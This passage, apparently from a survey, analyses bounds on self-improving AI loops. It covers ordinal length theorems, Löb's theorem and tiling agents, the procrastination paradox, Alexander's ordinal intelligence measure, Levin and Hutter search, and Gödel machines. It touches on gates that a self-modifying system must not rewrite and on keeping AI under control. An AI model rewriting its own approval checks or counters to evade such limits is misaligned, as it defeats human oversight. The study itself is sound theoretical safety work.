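For ordinals below ε₀, Schmitz proves an exact formula for the length of the longest descent, which always moves to the highest rank that the size limit allows. Suppose all ranks lie below ω², the first has size at most 3, and the limit rises by 1 at each step. The longest descent starts at ω·3 + 3 and counts down to ω·3, which takes four ranks. The limit is now 7, so the descent continues from ω·2 + 7 through eight ranks, followed by stretches of 16 and 32, for a total of 60 ranks. Figueira and colleagues give the same example with pairs in place of ordinals.

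If the limit doubles at each step instead, the first stretch still has four ranks, but the second starts at ω·2 + 48 and has 49. The third has about 2.7×10¹⁶ ranks, and the number of ranks in the last stretch has about eight quadrillion digits. Both cases start at rank ω·3 + 3 and differ only in the control function.

Schmitz also gives a short program that behaves like this. It stores three numbers, x, y and n. At each step it either lowers x by 1 and doubles n, or lowers y by 1, sets x to n and then doubles n. The pair (y, x) is a rank, and no step more than doubles the largest of the three numbers. If the program uses up x before each reduction of y, it can run for more steps than a tower of exponents whose height is the starting value of y.

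A rank made of d numbers gives a bound at level d + 1 of the fast-growing hierarchy if each step increases the size by at most a constant factor. Schmitz acknowledges that most practitioners want polynomial bounds, and that the fast-growing ones are far higher. These higher bounds are unavoidable for the whole class of programs with such ranks, because some of these programs do take that long, but a particular program may stop much sooner.

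### Length theorems without a single rank

Some gates compare versions on several measures without ordering the measures by priority. Suppose a gate records how many tests each version fails in each of k test suites. It accepts a new version only if, for each earlier version, there is at least one suite in which the new version fails fewer tests. The suites may grow over time, so the number of failures has no fixed upper limit.

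Dickson's lemma, a theorem about lists of k whole numbers, implies that this loop must stop. In any infinite sequence of such lists, some later list is at least as large as an earlier one in every position. The gate would have to reject that later version because it doesn't improve on the earlier one in any suite.

The lemma gives no bound unless something limits how large the numbers can become. Figueira and colleagues require every number in the ith list, counting from 0, to be less than f(i + t), where t reflects the size of the starting state. They prove that if f belongs to level γ of the fast-growing hierarchy, with γ at least 1, the greatest possible length of the sequence is a function of t at level γ + k − 1. For a linear f, such as f(x) = 2x, this is level k. The bound can be exponential with two test suites and a tower of exponents with three.

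Kenneth McAloon's earlier analysis gave level k + 1 for linear control functions, and Peter Clote asked in 1986 whether that was the best possible. Figueira and colleagues proved a bound at a lower level and showed that this level is the best possible. For a control function F_γ, they construct sequences with at least F_{γ+k−1}(t) lists, so any general bound at a still lower level needs a further assumption about the process.

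The bound also depends on the form of the limit. For Dickson's lemma, the control function depends on the number of steps so far. If it depends instead on the size of the previous state, as in Schmitz's version, the bound is one level higher, because growth by a constant factor at every step produces exponential growth.

Putting the measures in order of priority can shorten the longest sequence without lowering the level. For pairs of numbers with f(x) = 2x and t = 1, the longest sequence has 8 pairs if the first number always takes priority. Figueira and colleagues give an example with 14 pairs when neither number has priority.

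A self-modifying program's state also includes text. By Higman's lemma, any infinite sequence of strings over a finite alphabet contains a string that can be obtained from a later one by deleting characters. A gate could therefore guarantee that a loop stops by rejecting every version that can be turned into an earlier one by deleting characters. For example, if the first version is the binary string 01, no later version can have a 0 anywhere before a 1. Each must be some number of 1s followed by some number of 0s, so the problem reduces to pairs of numbers and Dickson's lemma applies.

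Schmitz and Schnoebelen (2011), in *Multiply-Recursive Upper Bounds with Higman's Lemma*, prove the corresponding length theorem. For an alphabet of p letters, with p at least 2, the bound is at level ω^(p−1) if the control function is at some whole-number level. They cite a lower bound by Adam Cichoń showing that this is essentially optimal. The level is ω, the level of the Ackermann function, for programs written in binary, and ω¹²⁷ for programs written in the 128 characters of ASCII. A gate that relies only on Higman's lemma would therefore guarantee termination but give no useful deadline.

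Computer scientists use length theorems mainly to classify very hard problems. For example, *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) analyzes an algorithm that decides whether a system of counters that change by fixed amounts can get from one state to another. A length theorem for ordinals bounds the algorithm's running time at a whole-number level of the hierarchy for every fixed number of counters.

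The time each step takes rarely affects such a classification. Figueira and colleagues analyse another algorithm for counter machines, in which each round takes time proportional to the amount of data. Multiplying the number of rounds by the time per round leaves the total at the same level. But for an AI system whose bound is a few thousand accepted steps, the time per step could determine whether the bound is useful.

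### Learners that count down

Freivalds and Smith (1992), in *On the Role of Procrastination for Machine Learning*, applied ordinals to systems that revise their own hypotheses. As Ambainis (1997) describes it in *Inductive Inference and Constructive Ordinals*, a learner receives data about an unknown set and proposes one hypothesis after another. As in a limit computation, it succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct one. It also keeps an ordinal counter, which it must lower every time it changes its hypothesis.

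Suppose the unknown set contains all the whole numbers from some n upwards, and the learner sees its members one at a time in any order. The learner can sensibly guess that the set starts at the smallest number seen so far. If the data are 7, 9, 4, 12 and 2, it first guesses 7, then 4, and then 2.

No fixed number of changes, c, is enough for every set of this kind. An opponent can show the learner numbers from c + 1 upwards until it settles on the set that starts there, then reveal c, then c − 1, and so on down to 0. Each new number forces a change, making c + 1 changes. But a learner whose first number is m needs at most m changes, so the counter can start at ω and fall to m when that number arrives.

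A counter that starts at ω·2 lets a learner revise such an estimate once. At its first change of hypothesis, the learner might lower the counter to ω + 5. After five more changes the counter stands at ω, and at the next change the learner can lower it to any whole number, such as a million. With a counter that starts at ω², the learner can also wait for data before deciding how many revisions to allow itself. Ambainis, Jain and Sharma (1999) interpret the ordinal in *Ordinal mind change complexity of language identification* as a measure of how much a learner must revise its estimate of the changes still to come.

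The ordinal is larger when the learner's target is harder to identify. A pattern such as 0x1x describes all strings formed by replacing both copies of x with the same non-empty string. After one example, only finitely many patterns remain possible, so a counter that starts at ω is enough. For unions of up to n such sets of strings, the counter has to start at ωⁿ.

Ambainis also shows that if a learner makes only finitely many changes on every possible stream of data, the class of sets it can identify has an ordinal bound. Knowing that such a bound exists therefore tells us nothing about the number of changes beyond the fact that it is finite. To get a specific limit on the number of changes, we need a limit on how far the counter can jump. In the example of the sets that start at n, if no number in the data can exceed 1,000, the learner makes at most 1,000 changes.

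A program can only manipulate notations for ordinals, and there are many non-equivalent systems of notation. Ambainis found that the choice of system makes no difference to what learners can identify when the ordinals are small, but has a very large effect when they are bigger. A statement that a learner's counter starts at some large ordinal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the notation.

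As in Lu's example, a limit on the number of changes does not limit the time between them. A learner that has seen 7 can make at most seven changes, but the number 2 might appear only after a billion other items. If the counter reaches zero too early, the learner has to keep its last hypothesis even if the data contradict it, so a low limit can prevent it from finding the right answer.

### What a designer has to fix in advance

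To get a usable bound for a self-improvement loop, a designer must choose a rank that the gate can calculate, a starting value for it, and a control function. The gate must reject any proposal that does not lower the rank or that exceeds the control function. The program must also be unable to rewrite the counter or the code that checks it. Otherwise, one accepted step could raise the counter, and the proof of termination would no longer apply. In some systems in the next section, the rank is the strength of a logical theory rather than a count.

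Suppose a designer allows five redesigns and 200 adjustments to each design, including the first. The loop starts at rank (5, 200) and can accept at most 5 × 201 + 200 = 1,205 steps. If each redesign may double the previous design's adjustment limit, the maximum rises to 12,605 steps. If each redesign may square that limit, the last design alone could allow about 4×10⁷³ adjustments. Limiting the number of redesigns therefore gives little control over the total unless the designer also limits how many adjustments each redesign can allow.

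When every redesign has the same limit c, the number a × (c + 1) + b is itself a rank, and it falls by at least 1 at every accepted step. The designer could replace the pair with this single counter and get the same bound. A pair or a higher ordinal is useful when the right number of adjustments depends on what the system discovers. The designer can then let the system choose that number later, up to a maximum fixed at the start. A larger maximum gives the system more freedom to continue but weakens the bound.

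Like the M/d limit, such a bound covers only accepted steps, so the designer has to limit the search between them separately. The rank also does not measure improvement, and a single redesign could account for nearly all of the gain.

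## Self-modification that must be approved by proof

A gate that relies on tests can accept a harmful change that the tests miss. A stricter gate requires a proof that the change serves the system's goal, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which the next section covers. If the new version will also act on proofs, the current version has to prove that those proofs will be reliable, which a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 makes difficult.

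### Löb's theorem

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Let T be Peano arithmetic, or any stronger theory whose axioms a program can list. According to Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it already proves.

Löb's theorem applies, for example, to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians would agree that if Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove this conditional statement unless it can prove the conjecture itself. When φ is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

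The proof uses a self-referring sentence L, equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". If T proved L, it would also prove "T proves L", because checking a proof is mechanical, and φ follows from these two statements. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ". By the supposition, T then proves "if T proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore φ.

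### Why the successor gets a weaker theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, apply Löb's theorem to self-modification. They study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Each agent has a theory T and a goal G, and it takes an action, such as building a successor, only if it finds a proof in T that the action leads to G.

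Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require that a parent be able to approve a successor without predicting its actions. They call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. They require it because a parent that could foresee everything its successor would do could check each action separately, but would then gain little by building a more capable successor.

The parent's proof then has to rest on how the successor chooses its actions. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor takes an action only if its theory proves that the action leads to G. If the parent can also prove that whatever the successor's theory proves about actions leading to G is true, it can conclude that everything the successor does will lead to G.

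Löb's theorem blocks the second part when both agents use T. The parent would have to prove in T, for every action b open to the successor, "if T proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G". T would then prove that every b leads to G, including the disastrous ones, which a sound theory cannot do. The parent can complete the argument if the successor uses a weaker theory that T can prove sound in the relevant cases.

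### A tower of n theories

Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. T₁ adds to T₀, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on up to Tₙ. An agent that reasons with T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. If no agent may use less than Peano arithmetic, the agent with T₀ can approve no successor by this argument, so the sequence ends after three successors.

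An agent that starts with Tₙ can have a line of n successors. The designer sets the theory's starting level, a whole number that falls by 1 at every accepted step. Nothing else about the successors has to decline, so each can search for proofs faster than its parent, use more memory or control better tools.

The designer can easily choose a huge n. If Peano arithmetic is sound, T₁'s new axioms are true, so T₁ is sound too, and the same reasoning applies at every level. A designer who accepts Peano arithmetic therefore has no obvious reason to stop at a low level. Writing down the number 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 bits, and a program that recognizes the axioms of the theory at that level need not be much longer than one for T₁. Even at a billion replacements a second, the line would last about 3×10⁸³ years, so the limit, though real, would never affect an actual system.

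The designer can also postpone the choice of n. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every Tₙ. An agent that starts with T_ω can approve a first successor that uses Tₙ for any whole number n. An ordinal counter similarly lets a learner decide later how many revisions it needs.

Each successor loses some abstract mathematics. The agent at level 10¹⁰⁰ can prove that the theory one level down is consistent, and its successor cannot. It is hard to think of an engineering problem that would depend on this. A more serious restriction is that no successor can adopt an axiom that its parent cannot prove sound. Mathematicians sometimes accept new axioms because they seem plausible and useful, which the proof requirement would never allow.

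### Theories that descend forever

The tower ends because it has a lowest level. The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a computable series of consistent theories, each proving the next consistent, could go on forever. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) recounts that Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that it can, but not if a single weak theory can verify the whole series.

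More exactly, let EA be elementary arithmetic, a theory much weaker than Peano arithmetic. No program can list theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., all extending EA, such that T₀ is consistent and EA proves the general statement "for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". Such series exist if the statement only has to be true, rather than provable in EA, so the common summary that no such computable series exists leaves out a necessary condition.

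To prove the theorem, let DS be the claim that such a series exists, and suppose that DS is true. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent. Since T₀ extends EA, it also proves that every later link in the series holds. So T₀ proves that the series starting at T₁ is also such a series, and therefore proves DS. Because T₀ is consistent, EA together with DS is consistent. But EA together with DS can carry out this argument, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so DS is false.

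Mihály Bárász and Benja Fallenstein constructed an endless series of theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent. One version uses ZF, which is consistent as far as anyone knows. Let Tₙ be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if none of the first n possible proofs is a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". Each Tₙ can check the first n possible proofs, find no contradiction, and conclude that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Showing that this works for every n at once requires knowing that ZF is consistent, which EA cannot prove.

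If ZF is consistent, all these theories are sound. They can support an endless line of successors, but only for certain goals. One such goal is that a computable world never enters a forbidden state. If this goal fails, the world enters a forbidden state at some definite time, and the successor's theory can prove that by calculation. A consistent theory therefore never proves that the goal will hold when it won't, so proving the successor's theory consistent is enough.

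Other goals require more trust. The claim that a score eventually stops changing means that there is some round x such that the score is the same in every later round y. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statements of this form, "some x passes a mechanical test with every y". *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) proves that there is no computable series of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. This time the series need not be verifiable in a weak theory.

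Whether an endless series is possible depends on what each theory must prove about the next. A theory is 1-consistent if it proves no false statements of the simpler form "some x passes a mechanical test", and *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that there is an endless computable series in which each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent. For theories that also deal with sets of whole numbers, *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) proves that no endless series is possible if each theory must prove the truth of a much wider class of the next one's theorems. One of its proofs assigns each theory an ordinal and shows that an endless series would make the ordinals decrease forever, which is impossible.

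### The procrastination paradox

Bárász and Fallenstein's axiom can be strengthened so that each theory implies that everything the next one proves is true, rather than only that the next one is consistent. The theories are still consistent if ZF is, but each now proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that used such a theory could act on false conclusions without contradicting itself.

Yudkowsky described in 2013 how this can go wrong. An agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, but it doesn't matter when. Each day, the current agent can press the button or leave it to a successor with the same goal. It prefers to wait if it can prove that waiting is safe.

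The agent reasons that its successor will find some acceptable action, since pressing the button is always acceptable. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in its own theory that the action leads to somebody pressing the button. The agent's theory implies that whatever the successor's theory proves is true, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

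Each proof is valid in the theory that the agent uses, but the theories cannot all be sound, because the first one proves that somebody will press the button. In the strengthened series, each theory proves that ZF has a contradiction somewhere, beyond which the chain of trust would break and an agent would have to press the button. If ZF is consistent, there is no such point.

The problem does not arise in a finite tower, because the agent with T₀ cannot approve a successor and has to press the button itself. A deadline also solves it. If the button must be pressed by day 30, earlier agents can safely wait, but the agent on day 30 has to press it. The original goal requires only that the button be pressed after finitely many steps, so, like a termination proof without a bound, it sets no last day for doing so.

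### Trust for an unspecified number of steps

Parametric polymorphism, another approach from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work, lets every agent in the line use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. For every statement φ about κ, it has the axiom "if this theory proves φ for κ, and κ is greater than 0, then φ is true for κ − 1". Löb's theorem does not apply, because the axiom's conclusion is slightly weaker than the statement proved.

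An agent now has to prove that nothing bad will happen during the next κ steps. Its successor, which starts one step later, has to prove the same. The agent can conclude from the successor's proof only that the successor will be safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step before the successor starts gives the κ steps that the agent has to prove safe. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, so the sequence of successors can continue indefinitely.

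The theory's theorems are true whichever whole number κ stands for. A designer who accepts this can replace κ with any number and get a guarantee for that many steps. The agent cannot, because it cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0. An agent that had to get the button pressed within κ steps would therefore have to press it immediately, which avoids the paradox but rules out sensible delays.

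### Probability in place of proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which concerns proof, does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. That year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction, as long as it has only approximate information about them. If its probability for φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system assigns probability 1 to that fact, but it need not assign probability 1 to the exact value.

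The only consistent probability for the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 1/2" is exactly 1/2. If the probability were below 1/2, the system would be certain of that, and so would give the sentence probability 1. If it were above 1/2, the system would be certain that the sentence was false and give it probability 0. The system cannot tell whether the value is exactly 1/2 or very slightly off. No feasible computation can produce probabilities with this near-complete self-knowledge.

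*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement of proof and studies agents that choose whatever they expect to be best. An agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would face.

Their first theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at the start, including a response to every possible observation. Any policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behavior without it. If only outward behavior affects the outcome, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this theorem because the agent plans everything in advance, contrary to the Vingean principle.

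An agent that chooses one action at a time may fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks it probably chose red the first time, it will choose red again, even though it would earn more by choosing green twice. Such an agent might want to turn itself into one that plans all its actions together.

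Their main theorem for this second kind of agent therefore assumes that no such coordination problems occur. It also assumes that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation and cannot force further self-modifications. The agent knows its own decision rule but not what it will choose, yet it must estimate the value of its future choices as accurately as if it knew them. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results sketches, and they describe even the versions they hope for as "woefully unrealistic". A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims that an agent's estimates can fall short of this standard as long as the average error disappears as the agent learns.

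These theorems remove the falling rank, and therefore the limit on the number of successors. But they do so by describing an agent that sees nothing to gain from changing itself. A real system might rewrite itself because it calculates too slowly or estimates badly, and the assumptions exclude most such reasons. The theorems are about preserving a system's good properties and do not show that it could keep improving.

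### Alexander's ordinal measure

The mathematician Samuel Allen Alexander considers a kind of intelligence measured by the ordinals an agent can name. He argues that a successor with a single parent must have less of it than its parent, and that every line of such successors must therefore end.

A program can name an ordinal by printing other programs. A program that prints nothing names 0. A program that prints only the program for 0 names 1, and one that prints only the program for 1 names 2. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω. In general, a program qualifies as a name if everything it prints qualifies, and it names the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals named by its outputs.

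In Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, an agent spends eternity in an empty room listing everything it knows, and everything it lists is true. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal whose name it recognizes as a name. No agent can recognize all the names. If one could, a program that printed them all would itself be a name, and the ordinal it named would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

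Suppose a parent knows its child's code and knows that the child lists only truths. The parent can write a program P that prints every program the child lists as a name. Since the child is truthful, all these programs are valid names, so P is a valid name too, and the parent knows it. If the child can name every whole number but nothing higher, its intelligence is ω. P then names ω, so the parent's intelligence is at least ω + 1. The same argument works at any level, so the parent always ranks above the child.

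Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so there can be no infinite line of agents in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next. Alexander points out that this conclusion does not refer to intelligence, so it should interest even people who reject his measure of it. He takes the conclusion as evidence against an intelligence explosion. However, without a control function it gives no specific limit on the number of generations. A single parent can also have infinitely many children, each more intelligent than the one before, as long as they all rank below the parent.

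Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compares the result to the Knight-Darwin Law, a biological principle that no line of organisms can go on forever with only one parent in each generation. Alexander's version for AI also makes an exception for children with two parents. If two agents each write part of a child's code and keep it secret from each other, neither knows the whole code, but both can trust the child if they trust each other. The theorem then allows the child to outrank both parents. But if a single agent created both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child must still rank below that grandparent.

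Alexander suggests that people who want to keep AI under control might limit the variety of AI systems, or even build only one. That advice depends on whether real systems would meet the theorem's conditions.

### What the parent has to know

The condition about the code is fairly easy to meet, because a parent that designs a child alone will normally have the child's code. The parent can reason about this code without running it, so the theorem applies even if simulating the child would take too much computation. The theorem also still applies if the parent makes random choices in the design. If the parent knows only that the child is one of k possible agents, but is certain that the child is truthful, then it must know that all k are truthful, so each of them ranks below the parent.

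The truthfulness condition is much harder to meet, because the parent has to know that the child will never list a falsehood. A parent cannot know this even of an exact copy of itself, since a truthful agent of this kind that knows its own code cannot know that it is truthful. If the parent did know it, the theorem would give a contradiction, because a copy has the same rank as the original.

Without that certainty, a child can be more intelligent than its parent by Alexander's measure. This happens if a program names a higher ordinal than any the parent can name, and the parent gives the child an extra axiom stating that it does. The child is still truthful, but the parent only guessed that the axiom was true. If such guesses kept being right, each generation could be more intelligent than the last indefinitely. Most actual gates accept new versions based on tests, which carries the same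 kind of risk, so the theorem does not restrict them.

Alexander also considers a child that learns from the world after its creation. At any moment it has made only finitely many observations, so one could tell the parent about them and then compare the two. But the child may still outrank the parent as it was when it created the child, without those observations. If new outside information keeps raising the ranks, they do not have to fall over time. Lu's theorem on self-revision has a similar limitation, since it holds the system's outside information fixed.

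### Ordinals and practical ability

Alexander argues that naming ever larger ordinals takes pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalize. Getting from ω to ω·2 and then to ω² requires noticing how each earlier method works and finding a way to go beyond it. The measure also has no maximum score that many different agents could reach. But an agent could be good at solving problems and still be bad at naming ordinals. Alexander does not claim this is the one true measure of intelligence, and concedes that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name.

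A higher-ranked agent does not necessarily know everything a lower-ranked one knows. Each agent also has unlimited time to produce its list, so an ordinal counts the same whether the agent takes a second or a billion years to name it.

Alexander accepts that a child might be too fast for its parent to feasibly simulate, and that later generations might at first seem better at solving problems. He compares them to Kirby and Paris's hydra, which can grow even as its rank falls. But for anyone worried about what AI systems can do, the speed and skill of those generations could matter far more than their falling rank. For example, if a line starts at level 10¹⁰⁰ of the tower and each agent works twice as fast as its parent, after ten generations the agents would be 1,024 times as fast as the first and only ten levels lower.

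## The cost of finding and checking the next improvement

A self-improvement loop that can accept only a few steps may still run for an extremely long time, because each improvement can be hard to find. Some general search methods have a proved upper bound on that time. In standard big O notation, O(n²) means any running time that stays below some constant multiple of n² on large inputs. The notation leaves out the constant, so these bounds look excellent even though the constant can be large enough to make a method useless.

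### Searching through programs

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, the factors of a large number are hard to find, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. Finding a proposal that a loop's fast gate will accept is the same kind of problem.

Levin search runs all possible programs in parallel and checks their outputs, giving each program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. If a program of l bits finds a solution in time t, including the time to check it, Levin search takes at most 2ˡ × t (Hutter, 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*).

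If a 50-bit program, about as long as six characters of text, can find the solution in one second, Levin search may need 2⁵⁰ seconds, or about 36 million years. The method is practical for very short and fast programs, since a 20-bit program that takes a millisecond gives a bound of about 17 minutes. For a 415-byte program, the search may take about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long as the program itself.

The factor 2ˡ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. If the 50-bit program takes n² steps, Levin search takes at most 2⁵⁰ × n² steps, which is still O(n²). Up to this constant factor, Levin search is as fast as the best program for the problem, even if nobody has discovered that program.

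### Searching through proofs

Hutter's algorithm also works when answers are slow to check. It starts with a program that solves the problem correctly but perhaps slowly, and searches for proofs that other programs compute the same function faster. Three processes share the computer. The first uses 10% of the computing time to go through all possible proofs and list each program proved equivalent to the original, along with a proved limit on its running time. The second uses another 10% to calculate these limits for the current input x and keep track of the program with the lowest one. The third uses the remaining 80% to run the best program found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a run finishes.

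Let p be any program that has such a proof, let t(x) be its proved time limit, and let s(x) be the time needed to calculate that limit. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor 5 comes from the third process. Because its runs double in length, the first run longer than t(x) has at most 2t(x) steps. All the runs up to and including that one add up to less than twice its length, or at most 4t(x) steps. The process has only 80% of the computer, so these steps take 5t(x).

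The constant c covers the search for the proof. If the proof is L bits long, the search may have to try up to 2ᴸ⁺¹ proofs first, and the time to check each one grows with L². Even a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, makes c roughly 10³⁰⁹ steps, ignoring a further constant in the checking time. The constant d is 40 × 2ᵐ, where m is the combined length in bits of the program and the formula for its time limit.

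Matrix multiplication illustrates both the algorithm's guarantee and why it is impractical. The standard method multiplies two n × n matrices in about 2n³ steps, and Volker Strassen's method takes a constant times n²·⁸¹. If a method that takes a constant times n² log n steps exists and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm will match it to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices, even if nobody has discovered that method. But with c at 10³⁰⁹, those matrices would be too large for any computer to store. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and suggests that better theorem provers might reduce them.

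If the algorithm has to solve the same problem for many inputs, the first process can save its place in the list of proofs, so the loop spends time c only once. This would help if c were a month of computing, but not if it is 10³⁰⁹ steps.

Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that the proof system in Hutter's algorithm cannot prove the algorithm itself correct. If it could, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So the search would never approve Hutter's algorithm as a candidate.

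### The Gödel machine

Levin's and Hutter's search procedures never change, so they cannot reduce their own constants. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its search procedure. One part, the solver, works on tasks while another, the proof searcher, looks for useful rewrites.

The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function. Utility is typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. Slow computation uses up that lifetime, so the utility function accounts for the time spent searching.

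For each proposed rewrite, the searcher tries to prove a target theorem that making the rewrite at a certain time gives higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. The time must be slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. If the searcher finds a proof soon enough, the machine makes the rewrite. Moser and colleagues call this a proof-carrying gate.

Schmidhuber calls every rewrite that passes "globally optimal", but each is compared only with waiting, so a slow proof searcher makes it easier for a mediocre rewrite to pass. Suppose a machine has 100 days left and earns 1 point a day. It finds a rewrite that would earn 2 points a day, or 200 in total, but would delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would otherwise take 10 days to find a program that earns 5 points a day, waiting gives 10 + 90 × 5 = 460 points, and the target theorem is false.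 If it would take 90 days, waiting gives only 90 + 10 × 5 = 140 points, so the theorem is true and the machine may permanently adopt the worse program.

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. The procrastination paradox shows that a consistent theory can still prove false statements about what a later version will do, so the axioms also need to be true.

If a rewrite keeps a proof searcher, the target theorem must also cover everything the new searcher will later accept. Schmidhuber counts this as an advantage because a single proof then justifies a change to the program, to the part that improves the program, and to every level above that. But the machine must then reason about the reliability of its own future proofs, where Löb's theorem applies.

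### The wait for the first rewrite

Schmidhuber's initial searcher applies Levin's method to short programs that write proofs. Each program gets a share of the time according to a probability that the designer assigns, and by default every extra instruction lowers that probability. Suppose a program of ten instructions, each chosen from a set of 64, would prove a target theorem in a microsecond. Its share is 1/64¹⁰, so the searcher needs on the order of 37,000 years to find the proof.

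That estimate assumes that a target theorem is provable and that we know the length of the program that proves it. In practice, nobody knows either in advance. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove a target theorem, so it never rewrites itself.

If the machine's lifetime is unlimited, no program can calculate a deadline for the first rewrite in every case. Whether a rewrite is worth making can depend on whether a given Turing machine halts, so a program that could do this would solve the halting problem.

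A machine with a fixed lifetime must make any rewrite before that lifetime ends. For a machine that runs for 100 years, this means only that the first rewrite will come within 100 years or not at all.

Schmidhuber replies that people are no better off, because they can't prove the unprovable either, and that many useful rewrites may have short proofs. If a subroutine of the proof searcher could run twice as fast, for example, it may be easy to prove that the change is worth the time it takes to make. The machine would only have to show that its expected reward is higher with the change, not calculate the exact value. After the first success, the searcher can spend half its time on variations of proof methods that have already worked, and a rewrite could replace the searcher with a better one. But the machine has to find its first rewrite without this help.

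*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an attempt to build a Gödel machine. Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, had written Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own instructions, variables and pending function calls. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to pause and examine itself.

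The Gödel machine planned for Sleight was still unfinished. Steunebrink was working on a formal description of the system that the system itself could reason about, and he listed Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle code, including their own, that was running and changing during the proof. He also doubted that one could just start such a program and wait, so he was also working on systems that people would teach and correct as they grew. No full implementation of a Gödel machine is known.

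### Functions with no fastest program

The search methods above look for the best program, or at least one that is good enough. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no best program. For any program that computes such a function, another computes it in at most the logarithm of the first program's running time on all sufficiently large inputs. If the first program takes 10³⁰ steps on such an input, the second takes at most about 100. A third program improves on the second in the same way. Blum's theorem also holds for any other computable speedup.

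To construct such a function f, we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each input n, we run each program i up to n that we have not yet crossed off, stopping it after a number of steps equal to a tower of n − i twos. We cross off the lowest-numbered program that finishes in time and choose f(n) to differ from its output, so a program that computes f is never crossed off. If program i computes f, it can finish in time only when a lower-numbered program is crossed off instead, which happens at most once for each lower-numbered program. Program i must therefore take more steps than a tower of n − i twos on all but finitely many inputs.

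We can compute f faster by storing a table that shows when each of the first u programs gets crossed off. We then run only the later programs, which have lower time limits. For large n, the total time is at most a tower of n − u twos. Choosing u = i + 1 beats program i by a logarithm, and a still larger u always beats the new program.

The table always exists, because each program gets crossed off at most once. But to compile it, we would have to know that none of the first u programs will be crossed off at a later input. Running the programs never shows this, just as running one of Lu's systems never shows that its answer is final. In a 1971 follow-up paper, Blum proved that for large enough speedups, no single procedure can turn every program for such a function into a faster one.

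Self-improvement can therefore continue without end in principle, even if the function the program computes never changes. But no general procedure can supply the information a loop needs to keep finding the faster versions. Hutter's algorithm avoids this problem by considering only programs with proofs, and the Gödel machine likewise adopts only speedups it can prove useful.

The endless speedups also require infinitely many inputs. For inputs up to any fixed size, a program could store all the answers in a table, so further improvement could save only a limited amount of time. Blum designed his functions to have no fastest program, and his theorem gives no reason to expect the same of practical tasks such as translating text or designing chips.

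### Replacing proof with tests

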